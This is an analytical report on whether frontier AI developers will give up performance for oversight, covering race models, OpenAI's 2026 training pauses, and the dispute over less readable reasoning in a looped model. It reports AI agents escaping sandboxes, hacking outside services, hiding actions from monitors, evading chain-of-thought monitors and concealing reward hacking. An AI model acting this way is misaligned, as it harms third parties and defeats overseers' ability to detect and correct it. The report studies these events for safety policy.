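Safety here is the odds that a firm doesn't cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the firm is, and α and β measure how quickly its results improve with extra computing power. When θ, the size of the safety tax, is high, each improvement in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the firms' combined performance.

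If a firm doubles both kinds of compute, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 29% if θ is 2. This reasoning underlies the paper's first result, that for identical firms, more expensive computing power makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues checked this by solving many numerical cases but didn't prove it in general.

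If oversight gets harder quickly enough as models improve (θ above α/β), cheaper chips make competing developers less safe, even though each could afford more safety than before. OpenAI's researchers expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent, which suggests that θ is above zero for this kind of oversight but doesn't show that it is above α/β.

Subsidizing the more careful developer can also reduce overall safety. In the simulations, this often happened when the subsidy was modest and the firm was only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival. A related case in the paper suggests that this is because the rival cuts corners on safety to keep up, and the subsidized firm's extra spending on safety may not make up for it. A very large subsidy increased safety, because the rival could no longer compete and the subsidized firm could concentrate on safety.

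Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result for very large subsidies depends on a fixed prize. A real developer earns more from a better model even with no rivals, so it might spend much of the subsidy on performance. In their analysis, firms also choose only once and can't enter or leave the race, which makes it a poor guide to a market where new AI models appear every few months.

### Trust, repetition and what rivals can see

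In the two-firm example, trust doesn't help, because even a firm that is certain its rival will keep the feature gets 60 by dropping it and 56 by keeping it. Suppose instead that if either firm drops the feature, both face the risk of an accident that would drive customers away from AI altogether, with an expected loss of 8 points each. Each firm then does best by making the same choice as its rival. If the rival keeps the feature, a firm gets 56 by keeping it and 52 by dropping it. If the rival drops it, the firm gets 38 by keeping it and 42 by dropping it.

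Askell and colleagues give the general condition for cooperating. Let p be the probability that the rival keeps the feature. A firm should keep it when

p × (both keep) + (1 − p) × (lone keeper) > p × (lone dropper) + (1 − p) × (both drop)

where each phrase in brackets stands for the firm's payoff in that case. With a shared loss of 8, p has to be above 50%. With a shared loss of 20, anything above 20% is enough. So the more a firm fears an accident caused by either of them, the less it has to trust its rival. Apart from trust, the paper lists four things that make cooperation more likely: a larger gain when both cooperate, a smaller loss for a firm that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a larger loss when both defect.

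Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms in *Racing to Ruin* that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends on how advanced the leading firm is. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop no later than the point where further progress would raise the risk of disaster by a larger percentage than it would raise future profits. If they learn this too slowly, or if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain eventually.

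The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said that such an agreement would be hard to enforce. These statements don't show which kind of game the companies are in, because firms in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather both keep the feature than both drop it. The two games differ in whether a company would keep the agreement if it could break it unnoticed.

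Fudenberg and Koh's result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because the two papers concern different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals have done and can respond. Publishing benchmark scores might therefore intensify a race, while publishing whether a model's reasoning is still readable might help calm it. But at moderate levels of trust, a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

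Competition can also make firms more cautious than they would be if they decided together. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, two firms each decide whether to release a system now or test it first. The advantage of being early can push both to release prematurely, sometimes only because each expects the other to go ahead. But if in-house testing reveals little and the two systems are likely to share the same faults, each firm may hold back to learn from the other's release.

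Firms can have reason to keep the feature even without a shared danger if they face the choice repeatedly. Suppose the original two firms face the same choice with every new model, and each keeps the feature until the other drops it, then drops it for good. A firm that drops it first gains 4 points once and loses 6 points in every later round. That is worthwhile only if the firm values the next round's profit at less than 40% of this round's. A firm that values each round at 90% of the one before would keep the feature even if its rival took eight rounds to notice that it had been dropped. This is more hopeful than the single-round example, but it assumes that later rounds resemble the first. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, because a firm with a large enough lead has little to fear from retaliation.

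In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow firms to pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the best model is ahead of that research. When the danger is low, firms always race in the equilibria the paper studies most closely (stable patterns in which neither firm gains by changing course). When it is high, they can't both race all the time, and the leader will stop until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are stable, so two equally dangerous races could turn out differently depending on what the firms expect of each other.

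Pacing becomes harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them. A longer delay lets it build a larger lead before its rival responds. The same problem would arise if a developer dropped readable reasoning first in models that only its own researchers use. Rivals that would have matched its restraint might not learn of the change until the next public model came out.

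## Oversight costs that developers have accepted

A developer's past sacrifices are better evidence of what it will give up for oversight than any model of its incentives, provided that it really lost something and didn't get it back in another way. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-measured of the older cases, and OpenAI got back much more than it lost.

### Lower test scores and a better product

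*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. People ranked several answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings, then trained GPT-3 to write answers that the second model scored highly. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but InstructGPT did worse on standard tests of reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and translation from French to English, a loss the researchers called an "alignment tax".

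To reduce it, they mixed some of the text from GPT-3's original training into the new training. In simplified form, the model then trained to increase

reward − β × drift + γ × prediction

The reward is the second model's score. Drift is how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before reinforcement learning, and prediction is how well it predicts ordinary text. The weights β and γ set how much drift and prediction count. With the older text mixed in, the model recovered most of its losses. It passed GPT-3 on the test of everyday reasoning but stayed behind on reading comprehension and translation. Raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point, was simpler but worked less well than mixing in the older text.

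The remaining losses affected customers who used the model for those tasks, for as long as it was in use. OpenAI paid for the extra training, which took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. OpenAI accepted lower scores on a few tests because the product was better overall, and no accident or law prompted the change. This is weak evidence of what a developer would do for an oversight feature that customers never notice. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt methods with a high alignment tax.

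### Hidden reasoning in o1-preview

OpenAI did not reward or penalize its first reasoning model, o1-preview, for what it wrote in its chain of thought, so that training would give the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. When OpenAI released the model in September 2024, it also hid the chain of thought from customers. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes hiding the text as a way to protect that training policy over the long term. If customers could read the reasoning, they would presumably complain about anything rude or wrong in it, and OpenAI would be tempted to train the model to write something more presentable.

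In the first decision, OpenAI gave up the kind of improvement that Baker and colleagues got by training against a monitor. How much it lost this way on its commercial models is unknown. The second decision disadvantaged customers, who paid for reasoning that they couldn't read or use for debugging.

Pachocki acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI also hid the reasoning to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's output, but he writes that keeping the reasoning monitorable was the bigger priority. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, had listed competitive advantage and user experience alongside monitoring, without ranking them. Preventing distillation only explains why OpenAI hid the reasoning. OpenAI could have hidden it and still supervised it during training, so its decision not to supervise it is better evidence that the company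 would give up some performance for oversight.

That decision has lasted more than two years, and Pachocki writes that OpenAI has "strived" to keep to it. It covers less than it used to, because newer models mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.

### The Hugging Face incident and the August slowdown

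OpenAI accepted much larger costs in 2026. That July, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). Pachocki notes that the agents kept to one boundary by not trying to manipulate people, but went against the spirit of other values OpenAI had taught them.

OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other jobs one by one to decide which could restart.

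A second trigger followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reports that after testing Astra, the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

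OpenAI paused all internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules, although Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model's development specifically because of its hacking ability.

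On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller runs, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence that the models were aligned. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources towards safety as well.

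OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the incident, it mainly monitored frontier training runs and the agents its own staff used, which left some training and other work with tools unmonitored. The new rule covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and, for Astra, all other use with tools. The overhead of roughly 20% comes from this monitoring and varies a lot from job to job. Monitoring can also interrupt research, because OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively dismiss the most serious kind of alarm within 30 minutes. Even a false alarm can therefore stop a run.

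| What OpenAI gave up in 2026 | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident in July | Some restarted fairly quickly, others needed more work |
| Internal Astra work below the new security standard | Test results in early August | Many jobs still paused on August 18 |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Incident and test results | Two weeks |
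| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Incident and test results | Still on hold on August 18 |
| About 20% extra computing power for monitored work | Incident and test results | Continuing, with no stated end |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | An agent reached the internet in September | Until October 1 |

OpenAI and its researchers bore nearly all of these costs. Fortune reported that work on customer products continued during the August slowdown. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first, so researchers working on new capabilities probably waited longest. The company wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but did not quantify either.

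The slowdown delayed Astra's release only briefly, if at all. The model was on sale by September 11, no more than five weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown. Without the original release date, nobody outside the company can tell how much of that time was delay.

### The September pause

The pause that OpenAI described in October was separate from the two-week pause in the summer. It began after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This happened on the weekend of September 19–20. Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face incident were insufficient.

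BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, so the second pause lasted about eleven days at most. The article doesn't mention the large run that OpenAI put on hold in August, which may or may not have started since.

Before restarting, OpenAI moved its frontier training and testing into environments with no internet access and had teams of its own agents try to break out. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to keep a program contained), found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, so other companies also benefited.

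Containing models takes more work than it used to, partly because newer models give up less easily. OpenAI describes a model that it first tried out on a limited scale inside the company. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). A barrier that was good enough for the older models could therefore fail with the newer one.

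The two pauses, which got most of the attention, add up to about 25 days. Monitoring may have delayed OpenAI by about as much, if the company's computing grew fourfold a year and monitoring covered half of it. This comparison is rough. Some research continued during both pauses, so 25 days is too high for the company as a whole, but the largest run waited longer than two weeks.

Some of the costs became permanent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, makes sandboxes a standard part of research. Models now train offline, and work stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The outlet also reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model that trains offline can't use the real web, so OpenAI has to build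 an imitation, and any difference between the two could make the model perform slightly worse.

OpenAI proposed a further constraint on its own training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training restarted three days later. OpenAI was still writing a framework for this documentation and described full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration.

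### Restricted releases and other developers

In April 2026, Anthropic gave up sales as a precaution. It limited its new model Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared what others might do with the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) called Anthropic the first AI company to take this approach with a new model. It also reported that OpenAI was finishing a cybersecurity product that it planned to offer to only a few partners. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that by June, OpenAI had a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber that only vetted security companies and researchers could use, and that OpenAI was making it more permissive for them.

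When a developer restricts access to a model, it loses revenue from the customers it excludes, and those customers, some of whom have systems to defend, go without the model. The developer's loss may be modest, because the chosen companies can still pay and it gains a reputation for having a powerful model. Restricting access is also an oversight cost only in a loose sense. The developer can monitor a hundred vetted companies more easily than millions of people, but the model's reasoning is no easier to check.

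OpenAI, Google and Meta had all held models back before, citing the risk of misuse. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over about nine months in 2019. Google published a paper on its image generator Imagen in 2022 without letting the public use it, and Meta did the same with its speech generator Voicebox in 2023. These were research systems with no paying customers, so the companies mostly gave up attention and a head start.

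Anthropic has also accepted a running overhead close to OpenAI's 20%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters that check requests and answers for help with dangerous weapons. The filters raised the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of harmless requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic turned on filters of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold in its own policy. These filters mainly guard against misuse by customers, whereas OpenAI's monitors look for misbehavior by the model.

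Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in pausing. It argued that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behavior that might make a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links to a report that Anthropic's Claude had hacked three real companies, which is a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim about itself. If OpenAI was right to pause after its own breakout, Anthropic should explain why a smaller response was enough.

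Much less is known about what Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI spend on monitoring their own agents. Axios reported that all the frontier companies had begun to talk about "pacing" development, but talking about it does not require them to give anything up. A company's silence is not good evidence that it has spent nothing. OpenAI published its 20% figure after an incident that forced it to explain itself, and a rival that had spent just as much without an incident would have had less reason to publish.

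### Why OpenAI slowed down

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was repairing a failure. It began monitoring all training with tools only after its agents had hacked other companies, and it took its training offline after the next escape. OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The private benefit of oversight, b, was also unusually large for OpenAI, because a company whose agents keep breaking into other people's systems will eventually have to stop its research or pay for the damage.

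Developers have accepted oversight costs for reasons other than repairing a failure. OpenAI slowed Astra because of test results, and Anthropic restricted Mythos and added its filters to Opus 4 for similar reasons. A company can evidently accept a cost before anything goes wrong, at least when it has written down in advance which result should trigger it. Astra is the weakest of these examples because OpenAI made the decision only weeks after the Hugging Face incident, when ignoring a bad test result would have been very hard to defend.

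A shortage of computing power could have made the pauses easier to accept. Siddiqui reported that in September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position might be glad to pause some training and use the chips to serve customers. But this explanation fits the August pause poorly, because Astra wasn't yet on sale. OpenAI also added monitoring and used a lot of computing power to attack its own sandboxes, which a company would be unlikely to do just to free up chips. A shortage may have made the September pause easier to accept, but it makes the 20% overhead a greater sacrifice.

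Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. A company that says its model may be too dangerous to release yet is also advertising the model, and OpenAI had politicians to reassure. A news report posted by Rep. Lieu's office discussed OpenAI's new controls alongside a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Still, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause only after it had taken place, and some of what came out later was unflattering. BNN Bloomberg reported that METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its safeguards in use, but they had not verified this. Publicity could explain why OpenAI described its sacrifices so strongly, but not why it would actually stop training, unless it expected someone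 to find out if it hadn't.

OpenAI may also have been far enough ahead to give up some time for safety, like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race. Leads in Demirer and colleagues' data usually lasted a few months, so a leading developer could often lose 25 days and still be ahead. But Anthropic restricted Mythos when OpenAI was already finishing a rival product, which suggests that a developer doesn't need a large lead to give something up. A lead probably affects how long a developer will pause more than whether it pauses. None of OpenAI's pauses was long enough to show what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

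Of these explanations, repair has the most support, followed by the company's own written thresholds. In 2026, OpenAI was willing to lose weeks of training and spend a substantial share of its computing on monitoring once an accident or a test had made the danger concrete. These losses fell mainly on its research, where customers would barely notice them. Lasting losses in the product itself are rarer. InstructGPT's were small, and people liked the resulting model better. Customers had never seen the improvement that OpenAI gave up by not training on o1-preview's reasoning. With Astra, OpenAI accepted the cost of extra monitoring but kept a design that makes the model's reasoning less useful to the monitors.

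## The dispute over less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Fourteen months before OpenAI released Astra, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta jointly warned about designs that let a model reason without writing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that readable reasoning gives developers a rare but easily lost chance to catch a model that intends to misbehave. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that people on both sides of the Astra dispute had helped to write the warning. They included Jakub Pachocki and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who became one of the design's harshest critics.

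### What the 2025 paper asked for

The argument for monitoring starts from the design of the transformer, which nearly all frontier models use. Text enters at the bottom of a stack of layers, and each layer passes its results up to the next. While the model is working out one word, a higher layer's results cannot go back down to a lower layer. To use them there, the model has to write them down and read them back in. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the written text, which people can usually read because the model learned to write from human language.

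This applies only to tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks, models often write it out anyway, which helps a monitor, but they could stop. Even on hard tasks, the text may leave out the incriminating part of the reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues listed several ways a model's written reasoning could become less useful for oversight. If developers do much more reinforcement learning that rewards only results, models could drift away from plain English. Rewarding the chain of thought for being short or inoffensive could make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision. Even rewards for the final answer can affect the chain of thought, because the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) produce both. New architectures could also let models reason in internal numbers without writing their thoughts down. Korbak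 and colleagues cited work on such designs, including a paper by Geiping and colleagues on recurrent depth.

The researchers asked developers to test how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, whether altering its chain of thought changes its answer, and how often a monitor catches misbehavior. They said developers should publish the results in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer might return to an earlier version of a model if its chain of thought became harder to monitor during training. They also said developers should explain in the system card any decision to release a model with a new architecture and no monitorable chain of thought.

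The paper accepts that a small loss of monitorability could be worth a large improvement in alignment, and warns that firm commitments to keep the chain of thought in its current form could get in the way of better safety methods. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, addresses the commercial trade-off more directly, saying that developers might pass up a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The brief calls this one consideration among many. The developers' researchers had agreed that monitorability should be weighed, but not on how much performance to give up for it.

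### How recurrent depth works

An ordinary model turns the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through each layer once, and produces the next word. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes the numbers through some of its layers several times before it produces the next word, feeding the output of each pass into the next.

depth = layers outside the loop + (layers inside the loop × number of loops)

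Suppose a model has 40 layers and runs the middle 20 three times. Its depth is 20 + (20 × 3) = 80, twice that of an ordinary 40-layer model, though it has no more weights to store.

Each extra pass through a looped model's layers takes as much computing as the first. Looping saves resources by reducing time spent on memory access and by shortening answers. Chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, and a looped model does more computation with each weight. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) estimated that this makes it about 30% faster than an ordinary model doing the same amount of computation. Another estimate quoted there is that running a block of layers twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many weights. By that estimate, a model with 7.25 trillion weights would perform like one with 10 trillion.

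A model that does more work per word may need fewer words. If an ordinary model writes 2,500 words of reasoning to solve a problem, and a looped model writes only 1,000 but uses 50% more computing on each, the looped model uses 40% less computing in total. The technique is awkward for oversight because, in this invented example, the model saves computing by writing 1,500 fewer words for a monitor to read.

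Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explainers on language models, argues that less readable reasoning isn't unique to looping. In his view, reusing layers doesn't suppress the chain of thought, and a developer would get the same effect by making an ordinary model bigger.

### The disclosure and OpenAI's own findings

A few hours after The Information published its report on September 1, 2026, Pachocki replied on X that the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to keep confused reporting from setting off a race towards unmonitorable models. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) noted that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. Hashim explained that the number was meant to reassure because GPT-4 could do little in one step, so a model at most twice as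 deep must still write down much of its reasoning. "Neuralese" is the nickname for reasoning that a model carries on internally in a form people can't read. According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. In the system card, OpenAI reported that monitors relying on the chain of thought were less dependable than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could evade them in some tests, though mostly when researchers had told it to try. Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's first author, had by then moved to OpenAI. He wrote that the monitors OpenAI uses in practice, which also cover the model's actions, still worked reliably.

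OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, so it could still be safer overall despite being harder to monitor. But some of the evidence for this better behavior came from reading Astra's reasoning, and the finding is less certain because that reasoning is less readable.

Astra is part of a wider trend. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in the models the institute tests before release.

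### Architecture or general capability

OpenAI told reporters that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that this was not intentional, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Three days after the release, Pachocki gave three reasons in "An Alien Mind", none of which involves looping: reasoning is increasingly mixed with supervised messages, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it, and better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write nothing.

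OpenAI's November study tested this explanation more systematically. Pachocki and colleagues looked at four influences (pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models wrote) and at their effects on the two proxies for monitorability, unwritten reasoning and control over the chain of thought. For pretraining, the researchers used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

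perplexity = exp(−average log of the probability given to the correct next word)

A model that always gives the correct word a 1 in 8 chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one.

Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI's results in March 2026 had been more reassuring, because reinforcement learning had seemed to reduce that control. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and adds that architectural improvements such as looping can increase unwritten reasoning further.

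So the study supports Pachocki's view that monitorability would be falling even without looping, but it doesn't rule out that the architecture contributed. Astra's improvement at solving problems without written reasoning also seems unusually large. In one outside test, the problems it could solve half the time this way would take a person about four times as long as those Sol could, and seven times as long as those GPT-4 could. The AI Security Institute also found Astra by far the best OpenAI model at maths without written reasoning, but warned that some of the problems might have been in its training data.

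Pachocki's factor of two may be accurate and still not very comforting. According to the post on Astra's recurrent architecture, earlier experiments suggested that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the problems it can solve without writing. For a given increase in depth, then,

increase in problem length = 2^(log(increase in depth) ÷ log(1.3))

Doubling the depth gives about 6.2, which is close to the sevenfold gap between Astra and GPT-4. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the 1.3 figure is uncertain, looping old layers probably helps less than adding new ones, and Astra differs from GPT-4 in nearly every other way. But if the relationship holds even roughly, a modest increase in depth lets a model do a lot of reasoning that nobody can read.

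The two explanations differ in what a developer would have to give up for readable reasoning. If looping is the main cause, a developer can restore readability by returning to an ordinary design and losing some efficiency. If general capability is the cause, the developer would have to train a less capable model or find a new way to make a capable one readable. That is much harder to accept, since the developer sells capability. A rule against looping would also achieve little if developers could get the same depth by stacking more ordinary layers, although this makes training slower and more expensive.

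### Fear of a race

Greenblatt wrote that the reported design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Some critics softened after Pachocki's reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said the small size of the increase in depth was great news, but he still wanted companies to go no further until they had much better tools for alignment and for reading a model's internals.

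The remaining fear was mostly about the next model. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI had set the number of loops low but could raise it with little or no retraining. He also asked whether Astra's unwritten reasoning was above trend, which the outside tests suggest it was, and whether the architecture made it natural to add far more depth later.

Research is mixed on whether looped models can run more loops than they were trained with. The best-known one, Geiping and colleagues' Huginn, could use 64 loops after training mostly with fewer, but other researchers found that performance became unpredictable beyond the number used in training. The evidence on adding depth is mildly reassuring, because the largest looped model in the published research as of September uses few loops. That model, Loopie, has 20 billion weights and uses two loops, while Huginn has 3.5 billion weights and averaged 32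 loops in training. These findings come from a research summary that the post's author got from Anthropic's model Fable and had mostly not checked. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they apply to a model of Astra's size. The author guessed that Astra uses three or four loops.

Researchers also disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger, another signatory of the 2025 paper, has proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it never does more than 100,000 operations in a row without writing. One pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so that model could loop about 250 times without exceeding that limit. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, thinks such limits are far too loose. Experts in circuit complexity, the mathematics of what a computation of limited depth can do, told him that a depth limit achieves little unless it is very low. Redwood Research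 has proposed a more careful count that measures the longest run of computation between points rooted in natural language. A shared definition would at least let outsiders compare Astra with its rivals, which they can't do from a statement about "a factor of two".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. If looping makes one developer's model cheaper, rivals that refuse to use the technique are likely to lose customers. The researcher Alex Mallen added that the change might be hard to reverse, because if swarms of agents came to communicate in internal numbers for efficiency, going back to English would mean a huge loss of efficiency.

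Several people at OpenAI wanted the same restraint as the critics, provided that it bound every developer. Korbak, speaking for himself, wrote that the day a frontier developer trains a large model with fully opaque recurrence would be one of the darkest days in AI so far, and that he would love developers to commit together to preventing it. His colleague Micah Carroll, also speaking for himself, called for shared bounds on monitorability and thought a race set off by a false belief about Astra would be "incredibly stupid". In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed comparing developers by perplexity as a basis for common safety standards.

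The opposite view is that readable reasoning is too fragile to base safety plans on. The November study gives this some support. If every better model is harder to read, a developer that relies on readable reasoning can expect to lose it, and might do better to work on methods that examine a model's internal activity.

The problem with this view is that developers still need to be able to read models' reasoning for now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face incident. Korbak, who was as worried about the trend as anyone, wrote that OpenAI had no good substitute yet. Even a method that lasts only another year or two could be worth some loss of performance if it helps developers build and test its replacement, but it would be a mistake to accept a large, permanent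 loss for it.

### What other developers have done

No other frontier developer has announced that it uses recurrent depth. Commenters speculated in the spring that Anthropic's Mythos was a looped model, but this has not been confirmed. Some open models are known to loop their layers, including Nanbeige 4.2, which Raschka compares with Astra's reported design, and the research models Ouro and Loopie. The feared race among frontier developers is therefore not visible so far, but this is only weak evidence that it isn't happening, because three months is a short time to train a new frontier model and developers rarely publish their architectures.

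Developers have also put their models' readable reasoning at risk by accident. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it had broken its own rule by mistakenly grading some chains of thought in training that affected released models. According to CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, which reposts the announcement, OpenAI fixed the faulty reward systems and found no clear evidence of reduced monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer was fairly satisfied and thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

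Anthropic made the same kind of mistake, according to its own risk report. Before Astra, Claude models had much more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models did, and the accidental training may be one reason.

Google has measured how much damage such training can do. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a training run, separate from any product, that put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the chain of thought fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, this share stayed about the same. The run was small, but its results fit what Baker and colleagues found when they trained a model against a monitor.

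Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any other current model as of October. Nobody noticed when Google released it, because the test didn't exist yet. OpenAI took most of the criticism in September partly because it had published the results its critics quoted.

These accidents show another burden of oversight. Leaving the chain of thought alone takes work, even though it sounds like doing nothing, because the developer has to check every reward system in a very large training operation to make sure that none can see the reasoning. Two of the leading developers failed to do this, although they had good reason to want to.

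### What OpenAI was willing to give up

OpenAI's researchers say that they limited looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. If a deeper Astra would have been better or cheaper, the company gave up that improvement for legibility. But it has not published how a deeper version performed, and research on looped models suggests that a few loops may be the most efficient number, in which case OpenAI gave up nothing by limiting them.

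OpenAI's decisions after training are easier to judge. It knew that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, but released it with additional monitoring rather than going back to a more readable version or delaying release until it could restore the lost readability. The company was willing to spend computing power on oversight, but not to give up a much better product over a loss of readability that it considered manageable. In 2025, OpenAI had measured another option, a smaller model that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor, but it did not choose that for its flagship either.

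This is one decision by one company, and a fairly mild test of whether developers will sacrifice performance for oversight. According to OpenAI, looping caused little of the loss in readability, so giving it up would have restored little. The savings of 50% to 90% that Kahn cited came from studies of other models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what looping saved in Astra. A developer might refuse to make a large sacrifice for a small gain in readability but still make it to avoid losing readable reasoning altogether.

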